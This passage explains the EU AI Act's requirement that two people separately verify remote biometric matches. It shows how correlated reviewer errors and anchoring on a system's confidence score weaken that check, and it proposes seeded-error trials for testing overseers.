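When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 requires two competent people to verify the match separately before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The value of the second person depends on whether the two make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, only 4% of false matches will get past both. If the same lookalikes deceive both, 20% will still get through. The two are more likely to make the same mistake if they see the system's "match, 98%" before comparing the faces themselves.

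The standards for high-risk systems could make the requirement easier to test by specifying a trial in which people like the intended overseers review a set of answers that includes known errors. Providers would report how many errors those people correct and how many right answers they reject. Deployers could repeat the trial with their own staff and workload, since a laboratory result may not hold for someone who has 30 seconds per image.
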